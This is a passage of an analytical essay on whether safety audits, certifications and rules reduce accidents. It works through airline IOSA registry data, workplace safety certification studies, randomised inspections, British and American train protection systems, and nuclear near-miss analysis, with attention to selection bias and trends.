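The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors check how an airline manages and controls its operations, and airlines that pass go on the IOSA registry. According to an IATA fact sheet (2026), the audit manual contains 916 standards and the registry lists 449 airlines. IATA's members have to be on it. Another 94 airlines have joined without being members, and they have commercial reasons to do so. For example, the FAA uses the registry when it approves foreign airlines as codeshare partners, whose flights a US airline sells under its own name.

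In 2025, registered airlines had 30 accidents, or 0.98 per million flights. Unregistered airlines had 21, or 2.55 per million, which is 2.6 times the rate of registered airlines. These figures imply about 30.6 million flights by registered airlines and 8.2 million by the others.

Could the gap be luck? For two independent counts, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is roughly

√(1/30 + 1/21) ≈ 0.285,

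so the 95% interval runs from 2.6 × e^(−1.96 × 0.285) to 2.6 × e^(1.96 × 0.285), or from about 1.5 to 4.5. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The interval allows only for chance, however, and would be just as narrow if the whole gap were due to selection.

Registered airlines have long had a lower accident rate than other airlines, though the size of the gap varies. FlightGlobal reported rates of 1.48 for registered airlines and 4.99 for the rest in 2010–14, and IATA (2023) reported 0.70 and 2.82 for 2022. The figures for a single year can also change after publication. IATA's *2024 Full Year Accident Update* (2025) reported rates of 0.92 and 1.70 for 2024. A year later, after IATA had revised its definition of an accident and its flight data, the registered airlines' rate for 2024 was 1.09, and the revised totals imply about 2.4 for the rest.

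Comparisons based on deaths are less stable. IATA's "fatality risk" adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights, in millions. In 2024 it was 0.00 for unregistered airlines and 0.06 for the whole industry, so the unregistered airlines looked safer on this measure. In 2025 their figure rose to 0.45. With only seven or eight fatal accidents a year worldwide, a few crashes can reverse the ranking.

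IATA's fact sheet nevertheless describes the audit as "demonstrated to improve safety performance", citing the gap in accident rates as proof. That conclusion follows only if the audited airlines were not already safer than the others.

### Aircraft type

According to IATA, registered airlines fly mostly jets, while unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines). In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights (15 accidents), compared with 1.03 for jets (36 accidents).

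Suppose unregistered airlines flew every turboprop flight in the world. Turboprops had 15 accidents at a rate of 4.08 per million flights, which implies 3.7 million flights. The unregistered airlines' other 4.5 million flights would have been in jets and, at the average jet rate, would have had about 5 accidents. Aircraft type alone would then predict about 20 of these airlines' 21 accidents, leaving almost none to attribute to the lack of an audit.

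That assumption is too extreme, because IATA's members fly turboprops too. Their turboprops had only 1.08 accidents per million flights in 2025. IATA doesn't give the number of accidents behind this rate, but its published totals are consistent only if there were two, in about 1.9 million flights. The other figures in the table below come from subtraction.

| | IATA members | All other airlines |
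|---|---|---|
| Jets | 19 accidents in 27.1m flights (0.70 per million) | 17 in 7.8m (2.2) |
| Turboprops | 2 in 1.9m (1.08) | 13 in 1.8m (7.1) |
| All aircraft | 21 in 29.0m (0.72) | 30 in 9.7m (3.09) |

Members had the lower accident rate in both types of aircraft, so aircraft type can't account for the whole gap. It can't account for most of the gap between registered and unregistered airlines either. Unregistered airlines made at most 1.8 million turboprop flights, less than a quarter of their total, although IATA says they fly "mainly" turboprops. If aircraft type made no difference, we would expect them to have had 11 accidents. Using the average rate for each type raises that to at most 14. They had 21, so aircraft type explains at most 3 of the 10 extra accidents.

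The two types are very broad, though. Of the 15 turboprops that had accidents in 2025, five were Antonovs, a family of Soviet-designed transports, while others were ATR 72s, a common regional airliner. Turboprops include both old freighters using short runways and modern airliners using large airports, so some of the difference within the turboprop row may still come from the aircraft and where they fly.

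### Members that passed and non-members that passed

Some airlines on the registry do not belong to IATA, which allows a rough test of the audit. Registered airlines had 30 accidents. IATA's members, nearly all of which are registered, had 21 of them. Registered airlines outside IATA had the other nine, in about 1.6 million flights. Their rate was more than five accidents per million flights, about twice that of unregistered airlines.

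One year is too little data to judge by, and the registered non-members did much better in 2024, with one accident in about 1.4 million flights. Over the two years together, they had ten accidents in about 3 million flights, or a little over 3 per million, compared with about 2.5 per million for the unregistered airlines. But the flight totals for the registered non-members are imprecise because they come from subtracting rounded numbers, and ten accidents would also be consistent with a true rate a third below that of the unregistered airlines. It would be rash to conclude from these figures that the audit does nothing, let alone that it does harm.

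Still, if passing the audit makes IATA's members safer, non-members that passed should also be safer than airlines that did not. There was no sign of that in these two years. Much of the members' low rate may come from something else, such as their size, their wealth or the countries they fly from.

Accident rates vary widely by where airlines are based. IATA figures show 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines based in Africa and 0.16 for those based in North Asia. Comparing members with non-members within each region removes some of this difference, but leaves very few accidents in each group. African members had 1.60 accidents per million flights and African non-members had 22.62, based on six accidents in about 265,000 flights. In Asia-Pacific, members had the higher rate, at 1.08 compared with 0.50 for non-members.

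"Region" partly reflects how well governments supervise their airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits this supervision, and its *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* says that states implement 68.67% of its requirements on average. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) found that fatality rates were related to states' compliance with ICAO's standards, and also to their GDP and population. An earlier thesis by Spence (2013) reported that states with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth. A strict regulator could make an airline safer and also help it pass IATA's audit. State oversight would then be a confounder, though the correlation between compliance and lower fatality rates might also mean that ICAO's standards work.

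Since 2022 IATA has been moving to audits that concentrate on each airline's main risks. According to its fact sheet, the 229 such audits in 2025 found on average twice as many failures to meet standards as conventional audits did, though they checked fewer standards. Some airlines that passed a conventional audit may therefore have had unnoticed problems, and registered airlines have faced different levels of scrutiny.

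Comparing each airline's record before and after it joined the registry would show little, because most airlines would have no accidents in either period. Thirty accidents a year among 449 airlines is an average of one accident per airline every 15 years.

### Workplace certificates

Injuries at work are far more common than airliner accidents, so researchers can follow individual firms. Much of their work concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. According to OSHwiki, a European reference site on workplace safety and health, the standard was formally withdrawn in 2021, by which time certified companies had to move to its successor, ISO 45001. *The consequences of ISO 45001* mentions that few researchers have studied the newer standard's effects, because they lack data.

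OHSAS 18001 is a management system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. It requires an employer to have certain processes and procedures but doesn't set a maximum injury rate, so a factory can hold a certificate even if many of its workers are injured.

The most informative studies of these data usually combine two methods, matching and difference-in-differences. *Matching* pairs each firm that adopted a standard with a similar firm that did not. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) used it to study a programme in Ontario, Canada, that gives firms a rebate on their insurance premiums for putting safety measures in place. For each participant, the researchers looked for a firm that had never enrolled but was in the same size band and broad industry, had the same experience of earlier safety programmes,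 and had a similar history of injury claims. If several firms qualified, they chose one from the closest branch of the industry.

When there are too many characteristics to match one by one, researchers can combine them into a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics would adopt the standard. An adopter and a non-adopter with the same score were about equally likely to adopt, as far as the data show.

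The control firms had never enrolled, so Sivaraj and colleagues gave each one a date chosen at random from the real enrolment dates. They then compared injuries in the 36 months before that date with injuries in up to 48 months after it.

That comparison is the *difference-in-differences* part. Injury researchers usually express it as a ratio of the two changes instead of subtracting one from the other. With the figures from the earlier example, 5 to 3 for the adopters and 6 to 5 for the controls, the result is

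(3 ÷ 5) / (5 ÷ 6) = 0.72.

The adopters' rate ended up 28% lower than it would have been if it had fallen in the same proportion as the controls' rate.

Each method covers a weakness in the other. Matching can account only for recorded characteristics, and no database records whether the owner cares about safety. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of the owner's attitude if that attitude stays the same and would not have made the firm improve faster anyway. Neither method helps if something else changes when the firm adopts the standard. A construction company might hire a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces the old scaffolding. Any drop in injuries due to the new scaffolding would then look like an effect of the certificate. A firm might also seek certification after an unusually bad year, when its injury rate would probably have fallen anyway.

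The Ontario programme ran into an extreme case of this because it opened in November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. In the earliest participants' first year, their rate of injuries and illnesses that led to time off work rose 23% relative to the controls. When Sivaraj and colleagues excluded COVID-19 claims, the rate fell 5% instead, although neither change was statistically significant. Over the whole follow-up, excluding those claims changed the result for these firms from a 3% rise to a 9% fall. They could do this because COVID-19 had its own claim code, but no code identifies the effect of other changes at a firm, such as hiring a new safety manager.

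### Safer before, safer after, or both

The best evidence on OHSAS 18001 comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked private records from some of the world's largest certification bodies for 1995 to 2016 to government injury data for individual workplaces. It found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using propensity scores and difference-in-differences, it also estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%. On this evidence, both selection and the effect of certification help explain why certified workplaces have fewer injuries.

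Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, found that certified workplaces were safer than similar workplaces even before certification, but did not find that certification made them safer. They compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The certificates came from the Danish labour inspectorate's database, according to the University of Southern Denmark's description of the project. Two years before certification, the adopters' rate of severe accidents was 14% lower than the controls' rate, and three years after certification it was 15% lower. The researchers found no decrease when they counted all reportable accidents.

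The 15% gap after certification was statistically significant, but nearly all of it was already there two years earlier. If the researchers had looked only at the years after certification, they might have credited the standard with the gap.

The Danish result is weaker evidence against the standard than it first appears, partly because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals run from 0.76 to 0.98 for the first rate ratio and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the change from the first ratio to the second could be anything from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 18%, so a true benefit of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

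The other reason is that a workplace has to write procedures, train people and fix problems before an auditor will pass it. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that the adopters may have improved during this preparation, in which case the standard produced some of the 14% before certification. Accident records from five or six years before certification might settle the question by showing whether the gap opened during the preparations, which would point to the standard, or was there before anybody thought of applying, which would mean it was due to selection.

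In Canada, the main evidence comes from the Certificate of Recognition (COR), which industry bodies award to firms whose safety management passes an audit. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. The certified firms' rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 28% relative to the controls (interval 16% to 37%), and high-impact injuries fell by 20%. Injuries that led to no time off work did not fall.

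These averages depended heavily on the kind of firm. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and cautioned that even the construction result might reflect selection they could not measure. IHSA, which runs the scheme in Ontario, was less careful in its *COR Safer Workplaces Billboard*, which describes certified workplaces as "proven to be 28% safer". The 28% compares two changes over time in one class of injury, so it doesn't mean that a certified workplace has 28% fewer injuries than an uncertified one.

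A much larger study in Alberta found a smaller effect. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 others from 2000 to 2015. Injuries that caused workers to miss work fell 14% more among the certified firms than among the others, and disabling injuries only 3% more. According to ConstructConnect, the researchers thought the larger effect in Ontario might come from differences in the programme and the much larger size of the firms that take part there.

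*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) had the weakest design, because it used data from only one point in time for each firm. The data came from a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified, in which managers reported how many accidents their firms had in the previous two years. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others averaged 62, but certification explained no more than about 0.1% of the variation between firms.

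The Spanish figures for fatal accidents showed the opposite pattern, with 0.59 per 1,000 employees in certified firms and 0.05 in the rest. A handful of deaths in small firms could produce most of this difference, because each figure is an average of the individual firms' rates. One death in a firm with ten employees gives that firm a rate of 100 per 1,000. Averaged over 1,898 certified firms, that adds 0.05 to the group's figure, as much as the entire figure for the uncertified firms.

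### Why the results disagree

*Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a literature review, cites 12 works for the view that workplace safety certificates improve safety and 10 for the view that they make no difference. Some of this disagreement arises because safer firms are more likely to seek certificates in some cases, and less safe firms are in others.

In the Spanish data, 45% of construction firms had a certificate, and the industry had 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, 29% had one, and there were 18 accidents per 1,000. Dangerous industries seek certificates more often, perhaps because customers and regulators watch them more closely. Comparing all certified firms with all uncertified ones therefore makes certificates look worse than it should. Among construction firms alone, the certified ones had 105 minor accidents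 per 1,000 employees and the others had 186. This comparison may make certificates look better than it should, because the certified construction firms were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents. The American and Danish researchers compared similar workplaces and found that the safer ones were more likely to adopt standards. This is compatible with the Spanish pattern, since dangerous industries can adopt standards more often than other industries while the safer firms within each industry adopt them more often than their peers.

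The studies also measured different outcomes. Dyreborg and colleagues concentrated on severe accidents, and the Canadian researchers on injuries that caused lost working time. An employer can reduce lost-time injuries without making anybody safer, by giving injured workers light duties until they recover. This might explain why time lost to injury fell much more than some other measures in both Ontario and Alberta. It doesn't explain the American result well, because cases involving restricted work or a change of job fell there too.

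A standard's measured effect also depends on what adopters do with it. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found a small group of adopters with plenty of formal procedures but little specific work to prevent injuries. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many Spanish firms adopted OHSAS 18001 mainly for their image. If half the adopters change nothing, a standard that prevents 20% of injuries in the other half will show an average effect of about 10%. Some evidence suggests that the quality of adoption matters. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that injury rates differed between certified Canadian firms with low and high audit scores. But firms that were already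 safe would also tend to score well.

Differences between industries are harder to interpret. Macpherson and McLeod found a benefit from COR in construction and none elsewhere. Sivaraj and colleagues used the same insurer's data to study the newer Ontario programme, and found a 19% reduction in manufacturing and no clear effect in construction. Each programme may suit a different industry, but when researchers divide firms by industry, size and date of enrolment, some groups will do well by chance. I would want to see either pattern repeated before basing policy on it.

 

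The studies provide strong evidence of selection and moderate evidence that certification also prevents some injuries. The American and Canadian studies mostly estimate reductions between 10% and 30%, and the Danish data can't rule out the lower part of that range. All of these findings depend on the assumption that adopters and controls would have followed the same injury trend without the certificate, which matching can't prove.

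### Inspections chosen at random

Random assignment can remove the selection effect on average, which matching can't do. If a lottery decides which firms get a safety measure, the share of careful firms should be the same in both groups, apart from luck.

California's workplace safety regulator came close to running such a lottery when it picked some firms in some high-injury industries for inspection at random. Regulators often inspect a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms tend to look more dangerous than others. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary (2014)*, ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can therefore be highly inaccurate, even after matching.

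Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 controls that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Relative to the controls, the inspected firms' injury rate fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and their injury costs fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

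In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Levine (2012) compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial, which is slightly generous. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review by the US Labor Department's CLEAR service, points out that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew the firms, so they chose controls by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors could also skip some firms on their list, and a few of those may have ended up among the controls. CLEAR therefore rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Random selection still removes the most serious problem, because the inspected firms had not volunteered and the regulator had not singled them out as dangerous.

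The inspections test the effect of enforcement. Both groups of firms had to obey the same safety rules throughout, and the only planned difference was a visit from an inspector. If the rules themselves prevented a third of all injuries, they would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would not show it. It also would not show if the rules prevented none and the inspectors simply told people to repair whatever looked dangerous.

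The result supports the idea that a standard can work by giving assessors leverage over firms, but government inspectors have more leverage than most certifiers. Inspectors arrive uninvited and can impose penalties, whereas firms choose to apply for a certificate and can prepare for the audit. The 9.4% figure also excludes any injuries that uninspected firms prevented because they knew an inspector might come. To test the text of a standard in the same way, a regulator would have to choose at random which firms must follow it.

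## Rail: separating a rule's effect from a long decline in accidents

A regulator can pick firms at random for inspection, but a railway rule usually covers a whole country at once, so researchers tend to compare accident rates before and after the rule. This comparison nearly always overstates the rule's effect, because railway accidents have been declining for decades.

### How a useless rule can appear to work

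Suppose a railway has 100 accidents in one year, and better track, trains and training then cut the number by 6% every year. At the start of the sixth year, a rule that does nothing takes effect. The yearly accidents are:

before: 100, 94, 88, 83, 78 (average 89)

after: 73, 69, 65, 61, 57 (average 65)

The rule appears to have prevented 27% of accidents.

The steady fall is the *trend*. Researchers can account for it with an *interrupted time series*. They fit a trend to the years before the rule, extend it into the years afterwards, and compare that projection with what happened. Here the projection would match the actual figures, so the estimated effect would be zero. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the rule, which nobody can check directly.

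Even without a trend, accidents tend to fall after a new rule, because governments often make rules after an unusually bad year. Such a year is usually due partly to bad luck, and the next is unlikely to be as unlucky, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*. In 2016, 51 people died in train collisions and derailments in Europe, and in 2019 only nine did, according to PACTS, a British transport safety council. If the European Union had passed a useless rule at the end of 2016, deaths would still have been 82% lower three years later. The underlying accident rate was falling by less than 6% a year, which would have reduced deaths by only about 16% over three years, and most of the remaining drop was luck.

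The same thing could soon happen again. A high-speed derailment in southern Spain killed at least 39 people in January 2026, according to the Associated Press' *A look at some of Europe's deadliest train accidents in recent years* (2026). Two months later, the EU's transport commissioner promised new rail safety proposals, according to Agence Europe's *Apóstolos Tzitzikóstas announces railway safety proposals in second half of 2026* (2026). Deaths will probably be lower in the years after those proposals, whatever they contain.

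### Britain's Train Protection and Warning System

A rule is easier to assess if it requires a particular device by a known date. Regulations made in 1999 prohibit running a train in Britain without a train protection system, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Train protection systems*. The minimum is the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The fitting work was finished in 2003, according to Rail Engineer's *Issue 128* (2015).

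The number of signals passed at danger, the industry's term for running a red light, may not show whether TPWS works. The system often brakes a train only after it has passed the signal, so the total could stay the same even if TPWS worked perfectly. The Office of Rail and Road's *Signals passed at danger* reports that most such events have little or no potential to cause harm. The regulator also reports that the serious ones have become much less dangerous since TPWS was introduced, but that is a before-and-after comparison too.

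Fatal accidents make a better test, because Andrew Evans, an emeritus professor at Imperial College London, has classified every one since 1967 by whether automatic train protection could have prevented it. His *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns up to 2019, with 321 deaths. Train protection could have prevented 32 of these accidents, most of which involved a train passing a red signal, but not the other 49, such as derailments on broken track.

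Those 49 act as a comparison group. Better management or stronger trains could reduce both types of accident, but TPWS should reduce only the preventable type. This is a form of difference-in-differences that compares types of accident instead of adopters and non-adopters.

Evans models the expected number of accidents in a period as

α × k × e^(βt),

where k is the distance trains ran, t is the time in years, α sets the general level and β is the trend. Over the whole 53 years, the accident rate fell by 7.4% a year. That figure includes the years with TPWS, so projecting it forward would hide some of the system's effect. Fitting the formula only to the accidents up to 2001 gives a fall of between 5% and 6% a year for each type. The table compares the projections with what happened.

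| | Preventable by train protection | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents 1967–2001 (15.3bn train-km) | 32 | 47 |
| Expected 2002–2019 on the earlier trend | about 5 | about 6 |
| Actual 2002–2019 (10.0bn train-km) | 0 | 2 |

The preventable accidents disappeared. About five were expected, and the chance of having none was only about 1%, so a simple interrupted time series would attribute a large effect to TPWS. But the other accidents fell too, to a third of the number expected from their trend, and TPWS could not have caused that. If the same unknown improvements had cut the preventable accidents to a third, one or two would have been expected, and the chance of having none would have been about one in five.

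The last preventable accident was the Ladbroke Grove collision of October 1999, which killed 31 people, so the period without such accidents began about four years before engineers finished fitting TPWS. The fatal accidents are therefore compatible with a very effective system, but they are too few to prove that it was effective. Evans's categories also refer to full train protection, but TPWS has limitations when trains are speeding, as Britain's *Train Protection Strategy* acknowledges.

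Evans used a model to estimate that in 2003 these accidents would cause 4.1 deaths a year without TPWS and 2.5 with it, about 40% fewer. Both figures are for the same year, so the difference comes from the model, not from counting deaths before and after TPWS. The rail industry's Safety Risk Model, which combines accident data with expert judgement on about 130 kinds of event, gave an estimate of 6.7 deaths a year in 2002 without TPWS and 4.4 in 2004 with it. But its estimate had already fallen by more, from 11.3 to 6.7, between two earlier versions that both left TPWS out. Evans concludes that TPWS made a major contribution to safety, "though far from the only" one. That seems right, but the support for it comes mainly from engineers' knowledge of how the system stops trains.

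Britain has had two more fatal train accidents since 2019, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*. In one, at Talerddig in 2024, two passenger trains collided on a line with the more advanced European Train Control System. The rails were slippery, and automatic braking works less well when the wheels can't grip.

### Positive train control

The United States chose a more ambitious system, positive train control (PTC), which is designed to prevent four types of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. Congress required it in 2008 after a series of crashes, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). One of them killed 25 people at Chatsworth, California, that September.

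Regression to the mean therefore affects any comparison that starts in 2008. The system also had no single start date. Congress first set a deadline of 2015, then moved it to 2018 and allowed some railroads until the end of 2020, according to the web page *Positive Train Control (PTC)* from the US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration. The agency's *Positive Train Control* (2021) gives the completion date as 29 December 2020, when the system covered 57,536 miles of track. Railroads had been switching it on in stages, so an analysis that treated all the years before 2021 as the period without it would underestimate its effect.

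Researchers could use the staged start to compare lines equipped early with lines equipped late. They would need each line's switchover date, accidents and train-miles. Lines the law left out would make a poor comparison group because they carry different traffic from the lines it covered, which had passenger trains or certain hazardous cargoes. Nobody seems to have published such a study, or any estimate of PTC's effect that allows for the long decline in accidents.

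The NTSB has counted 154 accidents that PTC would have prevented among those it investigated between 1969 and 2019, or about three a year. If they were still happening at that rate in 2020, five years without one would be overwhelming evidence for PTC, because the chance of that without PTC would be about one in three million. But if better training and signalling had already reduced the rate to one every two years, the chance would be 8%. We can't tell from a 50-year average which rate was right for 2020.

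It is hard to see PTC's effect in broader statistics. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirms Rail Safety Progress with Record-Low Injury & Accident Rates* reports that the number of train accidents per million train-miles was 33% lower in 2024 than in 2005, and 15% lower than in 2023. The rate fell another 14% in 2025, according to Transportation Today's *FRA: 2025 safest year in rail industry's record*. Accidents due to human factors fell by nearly 20% that year and those due to equipment by 12%. PTC's introduction can't explain a sudden improvement in 2025, because it had been complete for four years, even though a larger fall in human-factor accidents is what PTC should produce, since it guards against human error and not against broken axles.

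Total deaths would be even more misleading, because most people killed on railways are trespassers or people at level crossings, whose deaths PTC was not designed to prevent. In the EU in 2024, about two-thirds of those killed in rail accidents were on the tracks without permission and another quarter died at level crossings, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Safer Railroading* (2021) found that US rail deaths fell by 45% between 1991 and 2012 and then rose by 31% while railroads were installing PTC.

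US railroads also have to report how often PTC stopped a train when an accident was otherwise likely, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*. These counts measure the system's effect much more directly, because each stop involves a particular train and place. But the railroad still has to judge what would have happened without PTC. Some drivers would have braked in time, so the counts could easily overstate the number of accidents prevented.

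### Why signalling software standards are harder to test

EN 50128 is a European standard for the software in railway control and protection systems. Like DO-178C, it grades software by how much safety depends on it and requires more rigorous development at the higher grades. Most of its requirements are about process, such as how developers specify, test and document the software.

A researcher studying TPWS can pick out the accidents it could have prevented. This is not possible for EN 50128, because better reviews and tests could prevent many kinds of software fault, and each fault could affect the trains differently. Evans's list gives the type of accident, the speed and the age of the carriages, but not who wrote the signalling software or to what standard. Even an accident caused by faulty signalling may have nothing to do with software. For example, a wiring error caused the 1988 Clapham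 Junction collision, which killed 35 people.

Timing also makes the effect of EN 50128 harder to isolate than that of TPWS. There are records of which signals have TPWS and when it was fitted. Signalling software, however, can stay in use for decades, so any benefit from EN 50128 would arrive gradually, as new equipment replaced old, and would look like part of the long decline in accidents.

Train protection systems also contain software. If a process standard makes that software more reliable, the system's measured effect includes that benefit. Accident data can show that the whole system prevents collisions, but not whether software developed under a less demanding process would have worked just as well.

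### Europe's long decline

Evans has also tracked fatal train collisions and derailments across the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. According to the PACTS summary, their rate per train-kilometre fell by 5.6% a year between 1990 and 2019, with a 95% interval of 4.2% to 7.1%. By 2019 the estimated rate was 0.85 per billion train-kilometres, 78% lower than in 1990.

During this period the EU introduced common safety rules, starting with a directive in 2004. If the rules had sped up the decline, the trend should have become steeper. Evans's earlier *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* estimated a fall of 6.3% a year up to 2009. Adding another decade made the trend slightly shallower, but the difference is well within the margin of error. A single European trend can't show whether the common rules kept the decline going after the easiest improvements had been made or had no effect.

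The causes of accidents are more informative. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) describes the published update, Evans's *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (2021). The share of accidents caused by signals passed at danger fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, which Evans attributed to the spread of train protection. The ratio of these accidents to all others fell from 40:60 to 21:79, a decline of about 60%. Improvements that affected every cause equally would have left this ratio unchanged.

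This is better evidence for train protection than the overall decline is, but it isn't conclusive. According to the earlier summary, which also covers the years to 2019, the mix of causes appeared to have stayed the same. The 2010s had only about 50 of these accidents, so 21% is roughly ten, and reclassifying a few of them would change the result.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024) extends the series to 2022. It counts 18 fatal collisions and derailments in 2020–2022, whereas Evans's trend implied about ten. If the trend were exact, the chance of 18 or more would be about 2%. The long decline may have slowed, which would bias any interrupted time series analysis that assumes it continued. Such an analysis could easily have made a useful rule that took effect in 2020 look harmful.

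The agency also found at least a tenfold difference in death rates between the safest and most dangerous countries, although the common rules apply to all of them. It suspects that equipment is one of the main reasons, since some countries have far more train protection and better-protected level crossings than others. Researchers could compare countries that installed train protection at different times, but there were only 18 accidents in three years, so most countries had one or none.

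### Did deregulation make American railroads safer?

Between 1978 and 2013, accidents on the major US freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 a year to 1,867. In *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, Ellig and McLaughlin attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate over those years to economic deregulation, and little of it to safety rules. Both were researchers at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

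Their explanation is plausible. Before 1980, the government controlled most freight rates and made it difficult for railroads to drop unprofitable services. Some railroads went bankrupt, and many put off maintenance. The Staggers Act of 1980 removed most of these controls, which gave railroads the money to repair their track and more reason to do so. Railroads also began running more trains as single units from origin to destination, which reduced the dangerous work of switching cars.

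Ellig and McLaughlin measured safety regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "must", "shall" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each regulation applies to. By this measure, rail safety regulation had quadrupled since 1975. They compared the amounts of safety and economic regulation with accident rates and found that safety rules had helped mostly before 1980, when railroads had weaker commercial reasons to avoid accidents.

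The word count is a crude measure. It treats a "must" that requires automatic brakes the same as one that requires paperwork. If the most useful rules came first, later ones would add many words but little safety, even if repealing the whole set would be disastrous. The count also leaves out enforcement, which reduced injuries in the California study without any change in the rules. Governments also write rules in response to accidents, as Congress did after Chatsworth, so more rules can result from danger as well as protect against it.

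A more basic problem with the 89% is that federal rules apply to all the major railroads at once, so the data contain many railroads but only one Staggers Act and one history of federal safety rules. Anything else that gradually made railroads safer after 1980, such as better steel or better fault detectors, could be mistaken for an effect of deregulation. Adding a trend to the model only partly solves this, because deregulation would also have worked gradually, as railroads rebuilt their track over many years.

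Other countries' records provide a rough check on the 89% figure. US accidents fell by about 5% a year between 1978 and 2013, or 7% a year relative to freight traffic, which doubled. Europe's fatal train accidents fell by 5.6% a year without a Staggers Act. Evans's accident rate for Britain fell from 11.1 to 4.7 per billion train-kilometres between 1967–1971 and 1987–1991, while the state owned the railway. The comparison suggests that American accidents would have fallen a good deal without deregulation, so 89% looks too high. It can't show that deregulation had no effect, because these are different kinds of accident on very different railways.

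*The determinants of train fatalities* found that deregulation had not added to rail deaths and that spending on safety reduced them. This fits the view that healthier finances helped improve safety, but it doesn't show that safety rules were unimportant.

*The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin* cites the Mercatus result against requirements for minimum crew sizes and fixed inspection schedules in the debate over the Railway Safety Act of 2026, a bill that followed the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio. The result cannot show whether PTC works, because the data end in 2013, before most railroads had PTC running. The article accepts that the bill's strongest provisions target identifiable failures, such as overheating equipment that a detector could catch. On crew sizes, it notes that the rail regulator admitted in 2016 to having no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether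 trains with one crew member were more or less safe than trains with several.

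## Nuclear power: near misses as a substitute for accidents

Evans had 81 fatal train accidents to study in Britain alone. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant nuclear power accidents worldwide in over 18,500 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). All three badly damaged a reactor's core, the part that holds the fuel. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, puts the number of operating reactors in 2026 at 415, which adds about 415 reactor-years each year and brought the total to about 20,000 by late 2026.

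That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one every 16 years with 415 reactors. Because this estimate is based on only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,300 to one in 32,000 reactor-years. Detecting the effect of a standard that halved the rate would require roughly 70 accidents, which would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate at one every 16 years.

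Even if all three accidents had happened at plants that did not follow a certain standard, that would be weak evidence that the standard works. Suppose those plants accounted for half of all reactor-years. If the standard had no effect, all three accidents would still happen there by chance one time in eight.

### From a fire to a probability

Regulators therefore also study events that could have damaged a reactor core but did not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its staff screen the event reports that US plants must file, and for the more worrying ones they calculate how likely the event was to lead to core damage. If the probability is high enough, they call the event a precursor.

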